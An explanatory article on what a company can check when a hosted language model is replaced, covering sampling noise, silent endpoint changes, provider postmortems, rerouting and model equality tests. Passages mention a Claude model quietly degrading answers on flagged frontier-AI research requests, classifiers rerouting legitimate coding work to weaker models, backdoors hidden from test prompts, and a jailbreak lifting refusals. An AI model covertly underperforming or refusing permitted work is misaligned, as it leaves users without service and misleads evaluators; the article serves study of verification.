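# What a company can verify when it replaces one AI model with another

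## What it means for two models to be interchangeable

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most companies that build products on one send text to another firm's servers and get text back. The *provider* is the firm that hosts the model and sells access to it. The *deployer* is the company or agency that builds a product on a model it did not train. A deployer usually has only black-box access, which means it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the billions of numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds) or the systems that run the model. When the provider alters or retires the model, the deployer has to judge the replacement from outside.

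Verint, which sells customer-service software, recently had to replace the model behind its question-answering service, Claude 3 Haiku from the AI company Anthropic. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, which handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions and mainly helps contact-center staff while they deal with customers. Customers on Anthropic's own platform had two months to switch. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company gave notice on 19 February 2026 and retired the model on 20 April. Verint makes such a change roughly every 12 months, and each one affects every product built on the departing model.

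A service like Verint's reaches its model through an *endpoint*, an address at which one provider serves a named model. The model writes its answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the server picks among the likely tokens. Suppose the server is choosing between only two tokens, and one scores one point higher than the other. It picks the higher-scoring token 73 percent of the time at T = 1, 88 percent of the time at T = 0.5, and always as T approaches zero. A *log probability*, or *logprob*, is the logarithm of a token's probability at T = 1. In this example, the likelier token's logprob is about −0.31. Some endpoints return logprobs along with the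 text.

The name in the request also affects which model a company gets. A *pinned snapshot*, such as "claude-3-haiku-20240307", is an identifier that the provider presents as fixed. An *alias*, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, so the model behind it can change. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended specific versions over aliases for products in use. A missing date is no longer a reliable sign of an alias, because every identifier from the Claude 4.6 generation onward is a pinned snapshot, dated or not, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

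### Four kinds of swap

The model behind a product can change in four ways, which differ in how much the deployer can expect to stay the same.

In a *silent change*, the provider alters what an endpoint serves without notice and keeps the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists possible motives: to adopt faster software or hardware, to block a newly found way around the model's safety training, or to save money by serving a *quantized* copy, whose weights are stored at lower precision. A silent change need not alter the weights. Three times in 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

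*Rehosting* moves the deployer to another provider of the same open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download. The new host advertises the same model but may have compressed it or set it up wrongly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. The tests date from the summer of 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the same hosts now.

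A *successor from the same provider* is openly a different model, even when the provider presents the move as routine. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and recommends gpt-6-luna in its place. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes Claude Opus 5 as a "drop-in upgrade" for Claude Opus 4.8 but sets out two changes that can break existing code. One is that the new model reasons before answering by default, so software that treats the first block of the reply as the answer will fail. Its visible answers also run longer. A deployer with its tests ready can still move quickly. The customer-service company Intercom had results on GPT-4.1 within 48 hours of its release and moved over from GPT-4 in days, according to OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025), a vendor's account of a satisfied customer.

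Verint went further and switched to models from other vendors. It chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, as its main replacement, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the service had to process files. It ruled out two of OpenAI's open-weight models early because they could not reliably produce the XML format that the product requires. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the engineers added correctly formatted examples to its prompt. Verint was therefore replacing a model together with its prompt, and comparing the models without adapting the prompt would have ruled out Qwen3-32B.

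### Four claims a deployer might want to verify

"The new model is equivalent" can mean at least four things.

1. *Same weights.* The endpoint runs exactly the numbers that the deployer believes it runs.
2. *Same output distribution.* Write P(y|x) for the probability that the old model gives answer y to input x, and Q(y|x) for the new one. The claim is that P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every input x and every answer y.
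3. *No worse on the task.* On the deployer's own work, the new model's average score is at least the old model's score minus a margin δ, which the deployer fixes before testing (the non-inferiority margin).
4. *No new harmful behavior.* On no input is the replacement more likely than the old model to do damage, such as leaking another customer's details or inventing a refund policy.

Identical weights do not guarantee an identical output distribution. The Grok incidents are one counterexample, and changing the temperature setting would be another. Anthropic says that the weights behind an identifier in its own service stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which occasionally alters behavior slightly. Different weights can also compute the same function. For example, an engineer can reorder the units inside a layer of a neural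 network, along with their connections, which changes the weights file but not the model's outputs.

An identical output distribution implies both of the claims below it on the list. Any average score depends only on the inputs and the answers, so if the same inputs produce answers with the same probabilities, the expected score and the rate of every kind of harm are also the same. However, it is difficult to verify that the distributions match on every input. Chauvin and colleagues mention that an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains some trigger. A model with a backdoor could match the original on any set of test prompts that lacks the trigger.

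A replacement model can perform well on a task without having the same output distribution as the old model. On Verint's internal test set, Qwen3-32B answered correctly about 9.8 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90 percent interval from 4.2 to 16.2, so their output distributions clearly differed. A good average score also doesn't rule out new harm. For example, a replacement might answer 95 percent of billing questions correctly, up from 90 percent with the old model, but also follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A test set of ordinary billing questions would show the improvement but miss the new vulnerability.

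A model can do little harm and still be useless, as it would be if it answered "I don't know" to every question. Verint saw a mild form of this when its engineers used an automatic tool to rewrite the prompt for Nova 2 Lite. Errors on the internal test set fell, but the share of "I don't know" replies rose from 2.1 percent to between 6.4 and 7.5 percent. The company had decided in advance that an honest "I don't know" is better than a confident mistake, but that too many of them would still be unacceptable. A company has to make that judgment before it can say whether a new model is "no worse" than the old one.

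The right claim therefore depends on the kind of swap. After a silent change or a rehosting, the deployer was supposed to be getting the same thing as before, so a different output distribution is a finding whether or not quality suffered. Sameness is the wrong goal for a successor or another vendor's model, because the deployer is often switching to get better answers, which have to be different. The condition P = Q also treats the two models alike, so failing a test of equality cannot show which is better. A new model would also nearly always fail such a test. Gao and colleagues tried theirs on pairs drawn from 13 models, and it detected every substitution in every trial, except for pairs within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

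### Why the same request gets different answers

An unchanged model often gives different replies to the same question, so sending the old and new models the same question and comparing their replies is not a reliable way to check a replacement.

Most of the variation is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the server draws each token at random. At zero it always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary between runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists software regression suites among the tools that rely on the output repeating at temperature zero.

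The trouble comes from rounding. Computers hold these numbers at limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains how this affects customers. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. The server would produce the same outputs if it were given exactly the same set of requests, but no customer controls or sees the other customers' requests.

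Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the model ran on routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

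Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In one case, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, but "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another. Once one token differs, all the later ones can differ too. For a small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied across the 12 setups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That contest has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers have a large effect on the score. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical noise matters for tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

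A model's answer to the same request can vary even when the server is handling no other requests. Servers commonly save the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, with requests sent one at a time at temperature zero. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every logprob. For one model, answers that used saved results differed from freshly computed ones in 37 percent of tasks at 16-bit precision and in 82 percent at four-bit. In a companion test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

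Some apparent noise comes from a mistake in the test. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that runs spanning midnight sent the model different input tokens under nominally identical settings, and the resulting differences looked exactly like a hardware effect.

Comparing one reply from each model gives only weak evidence about whether the models are the same, even if the replies match. Many models give the same answer to an easy question, and at temperature zero a match shows only that the most probable tokens coincide. A tester can learn more by comparing many answers from each model.

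If a provider moves its service to new chips and the output probabilities shift slightly, Chauvin and colleagues count this as a change in the output distribution, reasoning that any systematic difference could affect a product. A deployer who only wants to know whether the weights are the same would call it a false alarm.

### What the tester can see

Many endpoints return only text, and some don't let the tester control randomness. Claude Opus 5, for example, returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. Even so, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from repeated one-token answers alone. This works because models asked for something random give certain characteristic answers more often than others.

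Logprobs give more information per request than text does, because they show part of the probability distribution, while a text response is a single sample from it. They also vary between identical requests, so a tester must average them. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

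A provider can also supply proof of what it runs, for example through hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software loaded on it. This helps establish which weights are running, a question that the model's answers can't settle, however many are collected, but it doesn't show whether those weights do the deployer's job well.

### How a statistical test decides

Suppose a deployer asks an endpoint the same 100 questions before and after a suspected change, and the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 80. The *null hypothesis* is that nothing changed and the drop is due to chance. To estimate how large a gap chance could produce, the deployer can pool all 200 graded answers, shuffle them into two random piles of 100, record the difference in correct answers between the piles, and repeat this many times. About 7 percent of shuffles produce a gap of ten or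 more in either direction, and that share is the *p-value*.

Before testing, the deployer must choose how small a p-value has to be for it to conclude that something changed. This threshold, the *significance level*, is also the rate of *false alarms*. At the customary 5 percent, when nothing has changed, one test in twenty will still report a change. A deployer that ran such a test every hour would get more than one false alarm a day on average.

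The fall from 90 to 80 does not count as a change by the 5 percent standard, but this does not show that the endpoint is the same. The test has low *power*, which is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. If accuracy had truly dropped from 90 to 80 percent, a test with 100 answers on each side would miss the drop more than half the time. Raising the power to about 80 percent would take a little over 200 answers a side, and detecting a smaller drop as reliably would take many more.

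## How hosted models change or are withdrawn

In mid-2023 many users of OpenAI's GPT-4 were convinced that the model had become worse since its release in March, but OpenAI denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to settle the dispute. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of an older model, GPT-3.5, on the same questions at a temperature of 0.1. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 recognized 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers as prime in March and 2.4 percent in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a general audience and called them "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

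### What the prime-number test measured

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program could have scored 100 percent by always answering "yes" or zero by always answering "no", without doing any arithmetic. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They then tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only their usual guess had changed.

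The revised paper adds 500 composite numbers to the test. On the combined set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. The original figures remain as the results for the primes, which make up half the test. On the composites, accuracy rose from about 70 percent to 99.8 percent, because the June version labeled almost every number composite.

The choice of numbers probably explains why that 70 percent differs so much from the critics' finding that the March version took nearly all composites for primes. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, which leaves only about one composite in twenty in that range. The March version could tell that 16,450 isn't prime because it is even. On numbers without small factors,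 it mostly listed the divisors to try and then gave an answer without trying them. The March version therefore did better than the other version on an ordinary mix of numbers, though both did badly on the harder ones.

Much of the March version's lead came from following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but only four in June, the length of "[No]". When the researchers removed the instruction, the gap was much smaller, with accuracy of 59.6 percent in March and 51.0 percent in June.

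Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behavior. A model gets its capabilities from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, while developers adjust its behavior often and cheaply by fine-tuning it afterwards. A lower score with one prompt shows that the behavior has changed, but a different prompt may still bring out the capability. If a deployer's product relies on a prompt that stops working, the product stops working too, even if the model is still capable of the task. In that case, the deployer may only have to rewrite the prompt instead of finding another model.

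In a simpler example from the same paper, the researchers gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that judges answers automatically, and told them to return only code. LeetCode accepted 52 percent of GPT-4's unedited answers in March and 10 percent in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which make a chat window display it neatly but are not valid Python. The critics complained that the test penalized the newer model for trying to be helpful and ignored whether the code was right. In the revised paper, the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, and the June version then passed 70 percent of the problems. With only 50 problems, that improvement over March could be luck. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. A company that fed GPT-4's output straight into a Python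 interpreter would still have had a broken product in June, though a few lines of code could have fixed it.

Results on the other tasks rose in some cases and fell in others. This table gives the revised paper's results as the percentage of questions answered correctly, except for the sensitive questions and opinion polls, where it gives the percentage that the model answered directly.

| Task (number of questions) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
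|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000) | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| "Happy numbers", a digit puzzle (500) | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion polls (1,506) | 97.6 | 22.1 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Multi-step factual questions (7,405) | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
| Code accepted as delivered (50) | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical licensing questions (340) | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
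| Visual puzzles (467) | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

Some of these changes look deliberate. GPT-4 directly answered 78 percent of the sensitive questions in March when given a popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, but only 31 percent in June. A provider would consider that an improvement, but the same update broke the code formatting. The opinion polls also include a measure of random variation, which the headline results lack. Between versions, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers to the polls changed. When the researchers ran a single version twice, 2.8 percent of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June one, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shift.

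These changes were not silent, because both versions carried dates in their names and OpenAI offered both through its API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model. A deployer that had pinned the March snapshot would have seen no difference until OpenAI withdrew it, while one that used an alias would have moved from March to June on OpenAI's schedule. The team compared two labelled versions, and Zaharia confirmed that they were not alleging deliberate degradation. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got weaker, but thought the missing release notes might matter more, since developers were building on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways". Detecting a silent change requires repeated tests of the same endpoint under the same name, which Chauvin and colleagues later ran on 189 endpoints.

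### Faults and edits under an unchanged name

The best-documented changes of this kind are those a provider explained afterwards, usually because users had complained. Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025 to explain three faults in its serving systems that had overlapped during August and early September. None of the faults involved new weights.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routers started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that accepted much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which corrupted the choice of tokens for Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4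 from 25 August. The third was a bug in the compiler for the same chips that disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first fixes went out on 2 September and the last on 18 September.

Anthropic took about four weeks to begin repairs, even though it runs its own tests and can see its own servers. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes from the postmortem, the company gives two reasons. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. And its privacy rules prevented engineers from reading the conversations in which users had seen the problem, unless the users had submitted them as feedback. Symptoms also varied across hardware, so the complaints looked like several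 unrelated problems.

An outside deployer would have had even less chance of detecting the fault in the early weeks. Suppose the model normally answers 90 percent of the deployer's test questions correctly and, pessimistically, that every misrouted request gets a wrong answer. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, accuracy drops to 89.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, the deployer would need roughly 28,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it began. With 16 percent misrouted, a little over 100 from each period would be enough. The real requirements would have been higher, since many misrouted requests presumably got correct answers.

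The fault also affected some users more than others. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up requests tend to go to the same server as the earlier one. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, encountered the fault at least once. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to the same model, it affected at most 0.18 percent of requests. Two companies using "Claude Sonnet 4" at the end of August could therefore have received very different service under the same model name.

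Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that bugs alone caused the decline. The technical detail in its account makes this believable, but customers cannot verify it, because with black-box access they see the same worse answers whatever the cause.

Six months later users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in March and April 2026:

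- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to cut delays. It announced this inside the product and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a feature that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the tool went on clearing it at every turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
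- On 16 April it added a length limit to the system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3 percent drop on one of them, and the company removed the limit on 20 April.

The faults did not affect the API, so a deployer that called the models directly would have found nothing wrong, but one that used the same models through the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, did get the faults. The length limit took effect the day Claude Opus 4.7 was released and worsened the performance of both that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 in early April with Opus 4.7 a week or so later in Claude Code was therefore comparing two models with different system prompts.

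Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 faults. In 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems, and the company credits the users who sent in specific, reproducible examples. I don't think this shows that Anthropic is unusually careless, because most providers publish far less about their failures.

Edits to Grok's system prompt changed its answers within hours. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI altered the prompt of the version that replies to posts on X to make it give a set answer on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that the edit had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White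 Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It had also blamed an unauthorized edit for biased political answers in February, and later in the year it withdrew further prompt changes after Grok posted racist replies, according to The Decoder (2025).

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Readers can now see what the company says the prompt is and when it changes, but they can't confirm that the running service uses that text. An employee who can bypass code review may also be able to change the prompt without publishing the change.

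### When a different model answers

Providers also send some requests to a different model on purpose, sometimes for safety. In those cases, a *classifier* (a small AI system that screens requests) flags a request as risky, and a less capable model answers it.

OpenAI rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2 when a classifier flagged them. On 12 February 2026 a paying user noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different, switched on its logs, and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the field that names the responding model. The user posted the log under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI was still planning to add notices at that point. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the product displayed one by the end of April, and lists dozens of reports from programmers whose legitimate work had set off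 the classifier.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 in June. In the model's system card, which describes its testing and safeguards, the company disclosed that it would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user (Willison, 2026). Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations. Within days Anthropic apologized, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. One developer's commentary, *Anthropic apologized for secretly throttling Claude Fable 5*, gives the company's estimate that the hidden safeguard affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. An outside test on general questions would have had almost no chance of detecting the safeguard, which users knew about because Anthropic had disclosed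 it.

Rerouting can spoil a test even when it is visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and the tool recorded the switch in a log event separate from the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs scored a mix of both models' answers as Fable 5's.

Both companies treat direct API calls differently. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, but no substitute answer, for flagged requests to the company's most cyber-capable models. Anthropic returns a technically successful response with the stop reason "refusal", and a developer can choose to have Opus 4.8 try the request instead. A deployer whose software checks only whether the call succeeded could mistake the refusal for an ordinary reply.

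Intermediaries also reroute traffic. On 20 July 2026, GitHub, which resells access to several companies' models, reported errors from the provider behind GPT-5.3-Codex and said it was automatically rerouting traffic to reduce the impact (GitHub, 2026). GitHub did not name the destination in the notice.

A company can most easily guard against these changes by recording the model name returned with every response and comparing it with the name in the request. This was enough to reveal the switch to GPT-5.2. It works only if the provider reports the name honestly, because the provider fills in that field and its value doesn't depend on the model's weights.

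### When the model goes away

A hosted model can also disappear abruptly, as Fable 5 did. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 and that Anthropic restored worldwide access about two weeks later, on 1 July. After its return, Fable 5 would fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE (2026).

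Providers give notice of ordinary retirements, and the best evidence on how deployers use that notice comes from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). Kim searched GitHub for *commits* (saved changes to a project's code, each with a short message) in which programmers moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had scheduled for retirement. The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. Kim could match 5,139 of the commits to an official retirement, and 3,933 concerned models that the provider had already shut down.

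Keyword searches return many false matches, so two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They judged only 62 percent to be real migrations. Most of the rest updated lists of models or documentation, or moved a project to the model in question rather than away from it. In the raw data, 72 percent of commits came after the shutdown date. This understated how late people migrated, because false matches were more common among commits from before a shutdown. After correcting for them, Kim estimated 82 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 79 to 84.

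In the abstract, Kim says these late migrations came after the application had started failing, but the readers classed only 40 percent of the real migrations made after a shutdown as repairs to a working product. They classed 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent as tidying. On those figures, about a third of all real migrations were late repairs. Some of the other late projects were probably not in use, and others may have stopped calling the model earlier and cleaned up the code afterwards.

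Failures were usually obvious because the provider returned a "not found" error and the feature stopped working. In about 8 percent of the real migrations, the product's own error handling hid the failure. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. The readers agreed that dated snapshots contributed to outages in 6 of 118 migrations. Pinning a snapshot keeps a deployer from moving to a new version unknowingly, but every request fails once the provider withdraws that snapshot.

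### Does longer notice help?

Late migration was most common where notice was shortest. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice for the models in the study, and 89 percent of migrations from those models were late, compared with 66 percent for OpenAI, which usually gave more notice. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, which Verint had to replace, and 86 percent of the matched commits came after the shutdown. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a full year's notice, about 13 percent did.

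Kim fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of migrating late to the logarithm of the notice period:

log(odds of migrating late) = a − 1.36 × log(days of notice)

Here a is a constant. Doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2 to the power −1.36, or about 0.39. The standard error is only 0.09, so the relationship looks very secure.

The link between notice and lateness is less certain than that. A provider sets one notice period for each retirement, so thousands of commits amount to only 13 separate cases. Across those 13, the rank correlation between notice and lateness is −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06. The formula also fits poorly in the middle of the range. Starting from Claude 3 Haiku, it predicts that somewhat under 60 percent of migrations would be late with six months' notice. Four OpenAI retirements had about that much notice, and 59, 79, 81 and 97 percent of their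 migrations were late.

This result depends heavily on the Assistants API, which was an unusual case. It was a whole interface rather than a single model, so leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have pushed people to plan ahead however much notice they had. Longer notice probably helps, if only because two months is a short time to rebuild and test a product, but the data don't show how much of the difference between 86 and 13 percent is due to notice.

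Google published an earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it released the model, later set a firm date of 31 March 2026, and then postponed it to 1 June. There were between 23 and 29 commits a week from February through July, with no surge around either date. After three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, the weekly number of fixes rose to 25 times its earlier level. A shutdown date that moves may not work as a deadline, though Kim notes that the projects in the sample may also have depended less on Google's model.

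### What deployers changed, and whether they tested it

The median migration added just 14 lines of code, or six for applications that only sent prompts. In 94 percent of cases the programmer had to edit the program's source code, from which Kim infers that the model's name was hard-coded there instead of stored in a settings file. Only 62 projects had fine-tuned the retired model, but they added a median of 693 lines because they had to redo the fine-tuning on a new one.

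Few deployers left the provider that had retired their model. Of the 2,236 commits with a named destination, 8 percent were switches to a different provider, and another 16 percent added a second provider alongside the first. Verint's move to other vendors' models was therefore unusual. Experience with an earlier retirement did not seem to help projects migrate on time much more often. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73 percent of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards. With so few projects, the true difference could be as large as 13 percentage points in either direction.

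Only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, a fixed set of tests for checking that a change has not made the product worse. Kim concludes that most projects swap models without measuring the effect. That may well be right, but commit messages are a poor record of testing, because a programmer can run a thorough evaluation and then write "update model name". In the code itself, 11 percent of the changes added a line that checks or evaluates output, but even that figure misses tests that already existed or are kept outside the project.

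The sample also leans toward projects that are unlikely to test. GitHub's public code includes many hobby projects and demonstrations, while a company like Verint keeps its code private. Kim found no link between a project's popularity and how late it migrated, which is some reassurance, but even a popular public project differs from a customer-service system that handles millions of chats a month. The search misses any project whose programmers did not name the old model in the message, and any that its owners abandoned when the model stopped working.

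## Testing whether two endpoints give the same distribution of answers

A company that moves an open-weight model to a new host, or suspects that its current host has changed something, wants to know whether two endpoints have the same output distribution. Gao and colleagues call this problem *model equality testing*, and their test needs only text. The company collects answers from the endpoint being tested and from a reference deployment, such as a copy of the published weights on its own machines. It then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

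### Comparing two collections of answers

The tester first chooses prompts, ideally ones that resemble its own traffic, and sends each to both endpoints several times with the same settings. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character excerpt of Wikipedia text in one of five languages. They set the temperature to 1, cut the answers off at 50 tokens, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each endpoint.

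Long answers rarely repeat word for word, even when they come from the same model, so counting exact matches reveals little. The test needs a way to score partial similarity, which statisticians call a *kernel*. Gao and colleagues chose one related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

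k(y, y′) = number of positions i where y_i = y′_i

If two endpoints behave alike, an answer from one should resemble the other's answers as closely as it resembles answers from its own. The *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far this fails to hold. For a single prompt,

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here E means the average, p and p′ are separate answers from the reference P, and q and q′ are separate answers from the endpoint Q. The tester adds the average similarity among P's answers to the average similarity among Q's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. With several prompts, the tester compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results.

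Suppose there is one prompt and every answer has three tokens, written here as letters. P gives ABC and ABD, and Q gives AEC and FEC. The two answers from P agree in two positions, and so do the two from Q. ABC agrees with AEC in two positions and with FEC in one, while ABD agrees with AEC in one and with FEC in none. The average over these four pairs is 1, so the statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

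To find out whether 2 is surprisingly large, the tester shuffles the labels, as in the earlier example with 200 graded answers. Four answers can form two pairs in three ways. Pairing ABC with either AEC or FEC gives −1. The real split gives the highest of the three values, but a random shuffle would produce it one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3. No set of four answers could give a smaller p-value, however different the endpoints were. With four answers from each side, there are 35 splits, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/35, or just under 3 percent. A real test has far too many splits to list, so a computer tries perhaps a thousand at random.

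The Hamming kernel measures only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. For example, one model might answer a two-part question with "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, while another answers "yes, no" or "no, yes" equally often. Each word is equally common in each position for both models, so the MMD is zero, even though the two never give the same answer. A kernel that counts only exact matches would detect any difference given enough data, but it needs far more than the Hamming kernel does. With 10 answers per prompt, it detected a four-bit copy of Llama-3 8B in about 5 percent of trials, no better than the false-alarm rate, while the Hamming kernel detected it in 93 percent.

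### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power by running it on pairs of models that they knew to be different. The reference was the full-precision model. The alternatives were quantized copies and a watermarked copy, whose word choices carry a statistical pattern that lets the provider recognize its own text later. Median power was 77.4 percent at 10 answers per prompt and a significance level of 5 percent. The results for individual models, as percentages of trials, varied widely:

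| Model | Four-bit copy | Eight-bit copy | Watermarked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93 | 79 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 8 | 62 |
| Llama-3 70B | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 30 | 72 |
| OLMo 7B | 99 | 36 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12 | 6 | 43 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63 | 24 | 75 |

The test had much less power to detect 16-bit copies of the 32-bit originals. Few deployers would mind, since 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision for serving a model. The weak results for eight-bit copies matter more, because a provider can save money by serving them.

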